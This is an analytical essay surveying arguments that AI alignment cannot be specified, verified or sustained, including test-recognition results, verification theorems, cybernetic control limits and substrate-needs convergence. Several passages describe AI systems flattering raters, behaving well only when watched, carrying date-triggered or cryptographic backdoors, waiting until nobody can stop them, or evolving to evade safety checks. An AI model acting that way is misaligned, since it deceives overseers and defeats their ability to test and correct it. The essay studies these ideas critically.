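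People can generalize from limited evidence because they bring assumptions to it, above all a preference for simple hypotheses. Simplicity is hard to define, though, since in a language where "grue" is a basic word, "green" is the complicated one. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, argues that the riddle has a solution if we define the complexity of a model's assumptions together with what counts as a direct measurement.

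A preference for simplicity counts against Arvan's most contrived alternatives, such as a lie timed for midnight on a particular date, but much less against the ones that alignment researchers worry about. "Tell people what they like to hear" is about as simple as "tell people the truth", and people who rate a model's answers during training may favour flattery. "Behave well while someone is watching" is simple too.

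In the journal article that the essay summarises, Arvan goes further and concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because the misaligned functions that fit the data vastly outnumber the aligned ones. Counting functions cannot establish this, since the same reasoning would make it nearly certain that the next emerald will be blue. The probability of misalignment depends on which functions training tends to produce, and nobody can work that out by listing the possible functions.

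### Looking inside the system

Interpretability researchers look for evidence beyond behaviour by trying to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. Arvan argues that they face the same problem, because they too study the network in only a tiny subset of the situations it could face. He rejects Anthropic's claim to have mapped the mind of a language model by isolating millions of concepts inside it.

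Some interpretability researchers accept part of this argument. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, which detects with 95% accuracy whether a text is positive or negative. That accuracy doesn't show that the probe has found the one direction in the network that represents sentiment. Many directions might work as well, and the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with sentiment. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which reports experiments on small networks, asks whether a unique explanation is achievable, and points to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. An engineer can safely use either version because the predictions are the same. Likewise, rival explanations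 of the hospital's software are a problem only if they predict that it will place different orders.

A language model also differs from an emerald in that its developer has a file containing all its parameters, which together with the code that runs them determine how it responds to any input. If the model has a rule for lying after a certain date, the rule is already in the file before that date, and an engineer can look for it or give the model a false date and see whether it lies. Arvan treats the decisive evidence as available only in the future, but for a model that nobody retrains, it already exists in the file. People are bad at reading it in that form, so the problem is difficult but not impossible in principle to solve.

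Yao describes a system whose catastrophic behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so finding that behaviour is as hard as breaking the cryptography. Somebody would have to build such a system deliberately, and Yao gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one. Even so, alignment researchers are cautious about how much of a system's internals they will be able to read. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that recent progress shows interpretability is possible, but concedes that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, whose author used to be more hopeful, argues against relying on interpretability for high-reliability safeguards.

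Arvan proposes getting adequate behaviour from AI the way societies get it from people, through police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct, deter bad conduct and correct offenders. This has some appeal, since hospitals rely on references, stock counts and the threat of prosecution to trust pharmacists with morphine, without verifying their minds. But deterrence also depends on prediction. We expect prison to deter burglars because of how people have responded to it before. If we cannot predict from past evidence how an AI system will behave in new conditions, we cannot predict that it will respond to penalties either. And if past evidence is good enough to justify relying on penalties, then testing has some value too.

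### Alignment as a problem of prediction

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest on AI risk, argue that prediction is the more basic problem. To know that a system is aligned, one must know whether its actions will tend to produce outcomes in some target set, such as those in which no patient gets an overdose. Knowing the system's goals might seem enough, since people can expect the Go program AlphaGo's next move to help it win even though they can't predict the move.

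Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that learning a system's goal doesn't remove the need to predict its behavior. If the goal is only a summary of what the system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits desire carrots because they eat them, then we have to predict the behavior to learn the goal. If the system picked up its goal in training, the goal may not be the intended one. A robot trained to find the red square in a maze might start painting the floor once it has red paint. Engineers would know a goal that they had written directly into the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard doing so as a technological fantasy for the kinds of AI that look most promising.

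They then argue that the prediction may be impossible. They say an intelligent agent cannot know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. If some fairly simple procedure could predict with certainty whether an AI would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. Since it cannot do that, there is no such procedure.

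Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that the premise about deliberation rests on intuition. It also blurs the difference between predicting a decision and predicting something about it. A chess program may search for an hour before it moves, but anyone can be certain beforehand that the move will be legal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that the argument does not rule out probable predictions, since people can be fairly sure without much reflection that they will not have ice cream for dinner. They would want any such prediction to come with a provable margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to get one for a general AI.

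*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to argue the point without relying on that intuition. A more intelligent agent has a better model of its surroundings, so a less intelligent agent would need an equally good model to predict all its behaviour, which by definition it lacks. This may be right about predicting everything the agent does, but an outcome can be predictable even when the actions leading to it are not. A child who cannot predict any of a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win. The essay also claims, more modestly and more plausibly, that people need to know a system's goals more precisely as it becomes more capable, because the better it is at pursuing a slightly wrong goal, the more harm it does.

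When *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* restated the prediction argument more briefly, a reader answered that proving safety had always been hopeless and that most of the alignment community had long accepted this. A defender of the argument replied that even people who are already pessimistic should become more so once they see that alignment depends on prediction, by which point the two were no longer arguing about whether alignment is impossible.

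### The theorems of Agarwal and Yao

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, gives the claim about testing a mathematical form and reaches the same trilemma as Gumbau Mezquita: no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. Agarwal supports this with two theorems. One is about computation and assumes that the systems to be checked include highly expressive neural networks. Checking such networks on all inputs is NP-hard, so no method is always fast if the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP is true. Agarwal also cites Rice's theorem for models that can perform any computation, but notes that language models in use are not strictly among them because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

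The other theorem assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs on that set. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, so it must classify both systems the same way. If it never certifies a misaligned system, it must also reject the aligned one, which makes it incomplete.

Agarwal illustrates this with systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above a threshold. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests outside that range cannot tell them apart. But a tester who knows the standard would try 0.05, which does tell them apart, and a verifier that can read the threshold needs no tests. The theorem about evidence thus holds for verifiers that only try inputs, although Agarwal defines a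 verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. The trilemma still holds for large networks because it already follows from the theorem about computation.

Agarwal showed the trade-off in a small experiment. He trained a network with 32 hidden units to keep its output at 0.5 or above throughout a square region of inputs, then applied a fast method that never certifies a false claim. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but not the whole region. Agarwal considers slower, exact methods practical for components of moderate size. He recommends that anyone claiming a system is safe state which guarantee the claim gives up, which inputs it covers and what it leaves out.

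Yao makes four assumptions. The first is that the system is flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large finite set of inputs. The second is that "safe" means causing no catastrophe on *any* possible input. The third is that the risk of catastrophe never falls as the error rate rises, and the fourth is that society tolerates less error as systems become more powerful. One resulting theorem is that for every finite audit, some system passes all the tests but fails catastrophically on an input outside them. This is correct and easy to prove, because such a system can be made by changing what a safe system does on one untested input. The theorem does not imply that developers are likely to build such a system.

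Yao also claims that robustly safe systems have measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen network parameters would have no chance of producing one. Yao argues that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can make any safe system unsafe. This is wrong for a system with safety margin to spare, because the proof treats the margin as a continuous function of the parameters, so a small enough change leaves the system safe. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random policies, which were simpler than the networks in the theorem, only 0.372%, or about 186, met the safety threshold. If safe policies had measure zero, the simulation would have produced none.

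A third claim concerns how much safety people will demand. Yao expects society to insist on at most one error in a billion decisions, and notes that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would still err about every 11.6 days. Yao argues that verifying that a system meets even this standard is intractable if the system is sufficiently complex. But the proof covers only error rates below 2^−*m*, where *m* is the number of bits in the input. For 100 bits, that means rates below about 1 in 10^30. One in a billion is far above this, and the gap widens as the input grows. If the hospital could sample real orders at random and recognise every mistake, 3 billion trials without an error would establish the standard with 95% confidence. That is a lot of testing, but it is not intractable in the theorem's sense.

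The theorems rest on what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules for good behaviour, but to teach those rules safely they would need examples that cover every rule, and so would need the list. The paradox overlooks that people can judge cases one at a time. A pharmacist can recognise a bad order without being able to state the rule it breaks. She still cannot be sure that software trained on her examples has learned the same distinction, but that problem is underdetermination again rather than a contradiction.

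Agarwal does not mention any machine check of the proofs. Yao's June 2025 paper reports that its core theorems were still being verified in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs line by line. Such a check ought to catch the gap in the argument about measure zero.

### Bridges, aircraft and systems that recognise a test

Engineers have long worked with bounded risk. Bridge designers estimate the loads a bridge will carry and add a margin, without proving that it will survive every possible load. Yao puts commercial aviation at roughly "six nines" of safety, or about one failure in a million, after a century of learning from crashes, and argues from this that nine nines for AI is a fantasy. But people are willing to fly without nine nines. For the hospital, 3 wrong orders in 10,000 might be fewer than its present staff make.

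Critics of this reply point out that an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a bridge carries loads the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Yao argues that average performance is a poor guide to how a capable system with the wrong objective will behave, because the system will seek out the rare cases that a random sample misses. Santos-Grueiro makes a related point about statistical inference, which normally assumes that the way something is measured does not change how it behaves. If a system responds to signs of a test, more tests of the same kind provide evidence only about how it behaves when tested.

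Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must reach a goal without falling into lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. One imagined agent avoids lava everywhere. Another depends on the guardrails and makes mistakes without them. A third stays on the safe path when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. Testing on these layouts cannot distinguish the three. Santos-Grueiro also showed that a language model can behave conditionally in this way, using ordinary fine-tuning to make a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when the signal was only implicit. Several developers and testers reported in 2026 that larger models suspect they are being tested without such fine-tuning.

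Volkswagen also installed software in its cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, so no number of further laboratory tests would have exposed it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. When a system can recognise a test, the results are therefore not reliable evidence of how it behaves in use, but that behaviour can still be discovered in other ways.

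Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between test and use. If the two are equally likely beforehand, and the system receives information *I* about which one it is in, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2*I*). A system that receives no information cannot behave differently, so the hospital's bound of 3 in 10,000 also applies to real orders. But the test must be very hard to distinguish from real use. For the formula to guarantee a difference of no more than another 3 in 10,000, *I* must be below about 0.000000045 nats (a unit of information), whereas a sign that fully revealed the test would provide 0.69 nats.

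The hospital could monitor real orders, which need no disguise, but it would then learn of a failure only after it had happened. That is tolerable when bandages arrive late, but monitoring is little help against a system that waits until nobody can stop it, which is the case Arvan has in mind.

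## Arguments from control theory and evolution that alignment cannot last

Some critics argue that even if people built a powerful AI system and knew it was aligned, it would not stay aligned. They draw on evolutionary theory and on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, worked out how many responses a regulator needs. Suppose that each week the hospital uses between zero and seven more pallets of saline than usual, which makes eight possible disturbances. The drug-supply system receives the week's demand figure in advance but has only two responses, placing the usual order or adding four pallets to it. Its best policy is to place the usual order when the extra demand is zero to three pallets and the larger order when it is four to seven.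 The stock then ends the week zero, one, two or three pallets below normal, so four outcomes remain possible.

No policy can do better, because one of the two orders has to cover at least four of the eight levels of demand, and the same order leaves a different stock for each level. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) gives the general rule, Ashby's law of requisite variety: the variety of outcomes cannot be less than the variety of disturbances divided by the variety of the regulator's responses. Here the minimum is 8 ÷ 2 = 4 different stock levels. To keep the stock at one level, the system would need eight different orders.

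Ashby's rule holds only if no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Many responses do. A roof, for example, keeps out rain, hail and snow. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the rule "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as a general truth may miss good ways of designing a controller. Passive buffering also helps, and *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a constant for it. In the hospital, the buffer might be a storeroom with a month's spare saline.

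One response can block many different actions, so Ashby's law does not imply that people cannot control a superintelligence just because it can do more things than they have responses to. A pharmacist can refuse a million different bad orders, and the outcome is the same each time because no drugs are supplied. She still has to recognise which orders are bad, which may be very hard, but that difficulty does not come from Ashby's law.

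The law also limits only how precise the outcome can be. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) concludes from it that a regulator with too little variety will struggle to achieve precise outcomes. If the hospital can manage with any stock from normal to three pallets short, two orders are enough.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes this tolerance in its definition of control, the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal can be a whole set of acceptable states of the world, so people might keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems around them. Chin and colleagues point out that, under the same definition, people can also lose control because AI disrupts something they depend on, even if no AI gains control of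 anything and none is close to superintelligent.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* to have shown that anyone who wants to regulate a system must make a model of it. Their theorem is much narrower than the everyday sense of "model" would suggest. If the claim were true in that everyday sense, it would be bad news for human control of AI, since people can hardly expect to build an accurate model of something much cleverer than they are.

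Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby first describe good regulation as keeping the outcome within a set of good ones, such as the shots in which a hunter hits a pheasant. In the proof, however, the best regulator is the one that gives the outcomes the lowest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

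*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* works through an example with three equally likely states. In one state, the regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. One outcome therefore occurs five times in six and the other once in six, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy would be zero.

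The general proof works the same way. Choosing at random between responses with different outcomes adds avoidable spread to the outcomes, so an optimal regulator never does it. It might still choose at random between responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. Each remaining regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

A rule such as "sound the alarm if the vaccine fridge is above 8 °C" would count as a model in the theorem's sense, though it doesn't describe how a fridge works. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2023) says the theorem's original paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen. He adds that the title's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing the structure of a system.

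The theorem also uses "good" in an unusual sense, to mean that the outcome has low entropy. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F (177 °C) is very good by this measure, but it would kill everyone in the room. The theorem may not cover ordinary thermostats, because they measure the temperature they control, while the regulator in the theorem's usual setup observes the cause of the disturbance. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem applied to regulators that respond to their own errors, although they considered them inferior. A reader of the explanation argued that it doesn't apply to them, because the standard diagram has no feedback loop.

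Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a result closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's famous title. They count a regulator as good if, from some starting point, it keeps the system within an acceptable set of states forever, for example by holding a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its sensors. But those beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem sets no minimum on how much a regulator must know about the system it controls. Brcic and Yampolskiy note in their survey that Conant and Ashby's own result concerns optimal control, and that a sufficiently good regulator need not be optimal.

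### Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI is uncontrollable

*On Controllability of AI*, by Yampolskiy, draws on both results and on evidence from many other fields. He first places the burden of proof on those who claim that people can control a superior intelligence. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they commit resources to it, and he knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that such control is possible. He then focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects developers to face it eventually and to have only one chance to control it.

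Yampolskiy thinks obedience is inadequate because orders can be ambiguous or contradictory. An AI acting as an ideal adviser might avoid those problems, but people would then depend on its judgement. He concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", which is not good enough in his view because he thinks safety cannot be partial when human survival is at stake.

The claim that a simpler mind cannot control a more complex one is an analogy with Ashby's law and does not follow from it. The law applies only once somebody has specified the disturbances to a system, the regulator's possible responses and the outcome of each combination. Nobody has done this for humanity and a superintelligence, or shown that the combinations meet the law's conditions.

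An air traffic controller has to cope with whatever snow falls, but the analogy also leaves out that the people who build an AI have some influence over what it will try to do. If the builders make a system that never tries to order a hundred times the usual dose of morphine, nobody needs a response to that order. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that a self-improving system may not stay as its designers made it, but that claim about how such systems change doesn't follow from Ashby's law or the good regulator theorem.

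The claim about partial safety is also doubtful. Although extinction is all or nothing, the risk of it comes in degrees, and a 1% risk is much better than a 50% risk. The best defence of Yampolskiy's view is that small risks add up. If an AI has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance that it does so within a thousand years is about 63%. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% of its value every year, the total risk never exceeds 10%, however long the AI runs. So it matters a great deal whether a system's errors build up over time or it gets better at correcting them. Landry and Ellen argue that the errors that matter must build up.

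### Machinery that maintains itself

Landry and Ellen's theory, substrate-needs convergence, concerns which of an AI's components survive and multiply, and does not depend on what the AI plans. It is easily confused with the better-known theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI with almost any goal will plan to acquire resources because they help it reach that goal.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps. It starts with an AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself. Hardware wears out, so the AI must make its own replacement parts, which means running mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Landry and Ellen regard such an AI as a changing population of connected parts rather than a single agent with one set of goals.

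*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of a dialogue by Landry, assumes a machine that can expand itself and has no limits on the decisions it makes. Nobody has built such a machine, and the argument does not apply if nobody ever does. A reader replied that there is no strong reason to build one. However, companies have an economic reason to automate one step of production after another, and they might eventually build one without ever deciding to. The premise is therefore plausible for some possible futures, but not inevitable.

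### Effects that no controller can fully track

The next premise is that no system, however intelligent, can track and correct all the effects it has on the world. Its sensors take in only part of what happens, and its models have to leave things out. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suggests that a planet run by machines may be more like three bodies orbiting one another than like a gas. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so physicists can predict its pressure. With three orbiting bodies, a tiny error in measuring their positions can grow exponentially until the forecast is useless.

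Ellen adds that greater intelligence does not solve the problem, because it requires more components, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components can form 45 pairs, or 1,023 groups of any size, while twenty can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups.

Landry and Ellen infer from this that an AI would need more control to preserve its values than any system can have. This is the fifth of the nine steps, and Ellen and several of the summary's readers agree that the argument depends on whether it is correct. The summary says that proving it is beyond its scope.

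One reply is that control only requires keeping outcomes within an acceptable range, which may not take much prediction. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable path under the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, and small engine burns every few weeks keep it on course. Its engineers do not need to know where it would be in twenty years without these burns. Similarly, an AI with the goal of keeping people alive would have to keep the temperature, air, water and food supply within limits people can tolerate, and correct them when they began to drift, but it would not have to predict every effect of every component.

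Ellen anticipates this reply in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, arguing that a system can measure and control temperature and pressure but would miss many of the countless subtler conditions that also matter. This has some force, since manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons for more than forty years before chemists realised in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. But governments then phased them out, and the ozone layer is recovering. Some harmful effects will surprise any controller, but the argument works only if these surprises arrive faster than the controller can deal with them, for as long as the machinery exists.

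*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* considers a similar objection, that the system would need to keep only a limited number of conditions in range. It answers that even if we ignore every other source of poisoning, the AI would have no reason to protect people, because they would have nothing to offer it in exchange. This reply addresses the AI's motives, but the objection was about whether an AI that wanted to protect people could do so.

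Another reader pointed out that people already run very complicated systems with very low failure rates, by operating them below their limits and installing backups so that small errors cancel out instead of accumulating. The reader argued that an intelligent machine should be better at this than people are.

Ellen agrees that engineers achieve very low failure rates but doubts that the comparison applies to learning systems. Backups work well in aircraft, where the code does not constantly change, but a learning system rewrites its code and rebuilds its hardware as it runs. Correcting a wrong bit is also much easier than defining an error in an entire automated economy.

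The summary's author gave another answer, that people depend on the living world and so have a reason to stop before they destroy it. Today's factories also need living workers, so a factory that made its surroundings unlivable would soon have nobody to run it. Machinery that maintained itself would need neither the living world nor workers, and could poison the air and keep running.

This answer explains well why nobody should expect a machine economy to be safe by default. (Needing workers is only a partial safeguard, since many factories have poisoned rivers while their own workers stayed healthy enough to work. But the people downstream could still vote, sue or strike, and industry needed their cooperation.) However, the answer shows only that a machine economy would lack one motive for safety. It doesn't show that there can be no other, and an aligned AI would by definition have one.

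A defender of the theory also cited the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door panel in flight, after two fatal crashes had led to closer oversight. Somebody had not put bolts back, and the checks did not catch the mistake. The case shows that extra control does not prevent every accident, but it is poor evidence that errors *must* accumulate, since airlines grounded similar aircraft and inspected them for the same fault.

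### Selection for whatever keeps the hardware going

If some effects always escape control, evolution can act on them. A stray particle may flip a bit in memory, a model may learn something unexpected, or a repair may connect two parts in a new way. Some of these changes happen to help the components behind them last longer or multiply, so those components spread without any intent to do so.

Ellen argues that safety checks cannot stop this because they remove only the variants they detect, which leaves the undetectable ones to multiply. He compares the process to a virus evolving to evade the immune system. He also expects selection to work against the safeguards themselves, since protecting people uses resources that the machinery could use to grow. Landry estimates that this process would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years, but *The convergent dynamic we missed*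 gives no calculation for that figure. Ellen expects the process to be fast because machines can copy working code almost perfectly and replace hardware within days or months.

A critic of that post replied that an aligned AI that had become the dominant power could suppress the selection. It could run many copies of itself that kept checking each other's software and shut down any copy that had changed. If each of five copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of developing a particular fault, the chance of all five having it would be one in 10^30.

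Ellen accepts that this works for individual bits but argues that it does not work at higher levels. A check of this kind can show that a file has changed, but not whether a change the system made on purpose, after learning something new, was good. A designer might try to protect the system's values from change and let everything else learn, since selection can act only on differences that components pass on. But a fixed instruction to protect patients would be of little use if the part of the system that recognises patients gradually came to recognise something else.

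Still, computer parts do not breed. Something has to order them, and a dominant AI could choose them partly by their effects on people, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. Breeders have also selected for traits they did not intend, such as pugs' breathing trouble, and Ellen would say that an AI would likewise miss some effects. Yet breeders have kept dogs fairly docile for thousands of years. Evolution by itself does not determine whether intended or unintended selection is stronger.

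Incentives and customs can also resist evolutionary pressure. One critic pointed to India, where many Hindus have refused to eat beef for centuries although cattle would be a convenient source of meat. A society of AIs might have a similar taboo against exploiting the Earth. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is a short time in evolution, that cattle and people need nearly the same environment, and that almost every machine would have to obey the taboo, because a few that broke it could multiply.

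The lay summary of Landry's dialogue makes the last point more strongly. It describes a barrier between the human world and the machine world, and claims that one momentary pinhole would be enough to destroy all life on the human side. This assumes that nothing on the human side could fight back. Conservationists have removed every rat from the island of South Georgia, where rats had been breeding since sailors brought them. An AI that protected people could presumably hunt down stray machines too, so the barrier would not have to be perfect.

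Others have replied that an aligned AI could work out the whole argument and shut down before it became dangerous. Ellen doubts that anyone could rely on this. Selection might already have changed the AI's goals by the time it understood the danger, or the components that were hardest to switch off might survive the attempt. Timing would matter a lot, since an AI still confined to a laboratory could stop far more easily than one that ran the world's factories. Even if the shutdown worked, it would save people from extinction without showing that alignment can last, because an AI that has to shut itself down to stay harmless is not much use as an aligned AI.

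### Conditions that people cannot survive

The final premise is that the conditions hardware needs would kill people. Ellen points out that making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, and that computation runs best in extreme cold. Hardware also lasts longer without the oxygen and water that living things need.

All of this is true, but chip factories already reach those temperatures inside furnaces, with people working safely in the same building, so making chips does not require a very hot planet. The more serious danger is competition for land, energy and materials, which does not depend on silicon. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* observes that people have outcompeted chimpanzees for resources even though the two species need very similar conditions.

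Critics have suggested that an aligned AI could avoid the conflict by moving most of its machinery to other planets, rebuilding itself from biological materials, or copying human minds into computers. Ellen replies that leaving Earth would take a lot of resources, so selection would favour the machines that stayed. He adds that a truly biological system would no longer be artificial, and that a copied mind would no longer be human. His reply about biological systems narrows his conclusion, because it allows that some powerful intelligence might live safely alongside people if it were made of much the same materials.

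Landry's dialogue also argues that people would have nothing to offer machines in exchange for safety, because machines would do physical and intellectual work better than people and would have no use for human reproduction. A reader objected that this merely restates the ordinary alignment problem, which is that an AI will not care about people unless someone makes it care, as alignment research aims to do.

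Landry responded with a "general theory of alignment convergence", which holds that two agents can stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism, meaning the way they take energy from their surroundings and use it to keep going. The theory would answer the objection, but it needs much more support than he gives it. People protect many things that have no metabolism. Museums, for example, keep old drawings in dim light to preserve the paper, even though this makes them harder for visitors to see. Landry could reply that such habits might not survive thousands of years of competition, but that again depends on whether selection defeats deliberate control, which was the point in dispute.

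### The attempt to turn the argument into a proof

Some supporters have claimed that substrate-needs convergence is provably true. Landry set out his reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and specialised analytical language, which few other researchers could check. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for volunteers at AI Safety Camp, acknowledged that nobody had yet turned it into a mathematical theorem. The project aimed to do so with the help of Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work on the long-term future, who had spent eight hours talking with Landry to understand the model. Two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the group.

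Sandberg proposed starting with a toy model to analyse the thesis that the resources needed for alignment become unattainable as the desired behaviour becomes more complex and abstract. The model represents the AI as a function that turns one string of zeros and ones into another. It classifies such functions by their complexity and by their "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly they mix information. In a very hashy function, changing one digit of the input can change the output in ways that are hard to predict. The question is whether a separate alignment system can keep the function's outputs within a desired set, and how large that system has to be.

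The plan was to draft at least one paper by the following April. Sandberg and two mathematicians began work on the model, but it is unclear whether the paper ever appeared. The first stage was meant to cover only the claim that no internal controller could contain an AI's effects, leaving for later the claim that those effects would converge on conditions lethal to all life.

A theorem about hashy functions would be useful because it would replace a vague comparison between control and evolution with something that other people could check. But it would not establish how hashy a real AI's effects on human survival would be. A fixed last step, such as the limit on morphine doses, can make one feature of the output predictable, however thoroughly the function mixes the rest. Landry and Ellen would need to show that no such step could keep people alive, whatever design the engineers choose.

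## Arguments that human values cannot be written down, learned or combined

The arguments about checking, testing and drift all assume that somebody can say what an aligned system would do. That is easy for a limit on morphine doses, but much harder when ten patients need a cancer drug and the hospital has enough for six. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that nothing a machine did in such cases could count as getting human values right. They mostly mean alignment with human values, so many of their arguments don't apply to a system that only has to do what the chief pharmacist intends.

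### Values fixed in advance

Spizzirri's case against fixed specifications combines three old philosophical problems. One comes from David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Spizzirri applies this to the choices that developers record when they train a model. Someone may pick one answer over another out of deep conviction, on a whim or because they misread the question, and the record is the same in each case. More records would not settle which choices were right. Gabriel agrees that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because people can be mistaken.

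Hume's gap is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because what people value is itself a fact about them. A hospital can decide that its system should follow patients' wishes, then use data to find out what those wishes are. Spizzirri objects that the usual way of doing this assumes each person has a utility function, a single scale that gives every outcome a score. In Spizzirri's view, that assumption is a moral commitment, although it is presented as a modelling choice.

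It is also false if value pluralism, which Spizzirri takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, is right, because a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes and under pluralism some pairs cannot be ranked. Developers can avoid ranking every pair by giving each outcome several scores and discarding only the options that do worse on all of them. But the system still has to act, and Spizzirri argues that it must then weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time.

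Choosing arbitrarily may be less bad than Spizzirri suggests. If mercy and equality have no ranking in some case, neither choice is a mistake, and a system that tosses a coin has not got anyone's values wrong. Pluralists also don't think that every trade-off is acceptable. Hardly anyone would let one patient die to spare another an hour's wait. A hospital could reasonably call its system aligned if it avoided trade-offs like that one and made any of the defensible ones.

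The remaining problem is a version of the frame problem, which was originally about how a program can work out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Spizzirri extends it to values. Developers write a system's values for the world as it is, but a capable system changes that world, and the words come to mean something different. Suppose developers train an assistant to get a user's consent before it does anything important, and by consent they mean explicit approval. The assistant becomes part of people's lives, and they start approving things because they have grown attached to it. Their approval is then no longer good evidence that they chose freely, but approval is all the assistant was trained to get.

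Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri's main argument is that they undermine one another. Richer data about people's choices might narrow Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", but if values conflict, the data will contain the same conflict. Scoring values separately preserves the conflict, but the meaning of what is scored changes as the system operates. New data would help, except that people provide it in the old vocabulary.

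The conclusion covers only systems that optimise a fixed value-object, such as a frozen reward function or a written list of principles. In the April 2026 version of the paper, Spizzirri says that such methods are often adequate for bounded tools under outside supervision, which would include the hospital's system, but become dangerous as systems gain capability and autonomy. Spizzirri calls the prediction that no closed system will stay robustly aligned "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty", which is a much weaker claim than impossibility in principle.

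The natural reply is to keep revising the values. Spizzirri thinks this is the right direction, but that retraining on a schedule only supplies a "fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri calls a system closed if its own operation can revise neither its objective nor its concepts, even if its parameters keep changing. An open system would revise both through continuing contact with people and with the consequences of its actions. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build one, and concedes that "open specification" may be a placeholder for a solution. Such a system's values might diverge from people's, or somebody might manipulate them, and the rules for supervising it might themselves become a fixed specification. A system free to redefine "harm" is also close to what Landry and Ellen fear, and for ordering drugs it looks less safe than a committee that rewrites the rules every year.

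Vinding makes the related claim that one person's preferences contain too little information to settle future dilemmas, just as our ancestors ten million years ago had no preferences about colonising space. The amount of information is not really the obstacle, because a short rule such as "fewer deaths are better" ranks an unlimited number of situations. But few people's preferences consist of short rules, and Vinding has better evidence in his own move from one form of utilitarianism to another after meeting a modest number of new arguments. If so few arguments can reverse a person's view, a machine with a perfect record of what she thinks today would still have to guess what she would think about a new dilemma, or wait and ask her.

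### Concepts that people never stop disputing

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, essentially contested. People who use these concepts agree that they matter but disagree about what properly counts as an example. Each side has respectable arguments but none that settles the dispute, and Gallie held that this continuing dispute is part of using the concept.

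A critic of alignment can argue from this that nobody can program a machine with fairness. If dispute is part of the concept of fairness, a developer who settles on one interpretation has replaced it with a different concept. A more careful definition would not help, because it would still be one side's definition.

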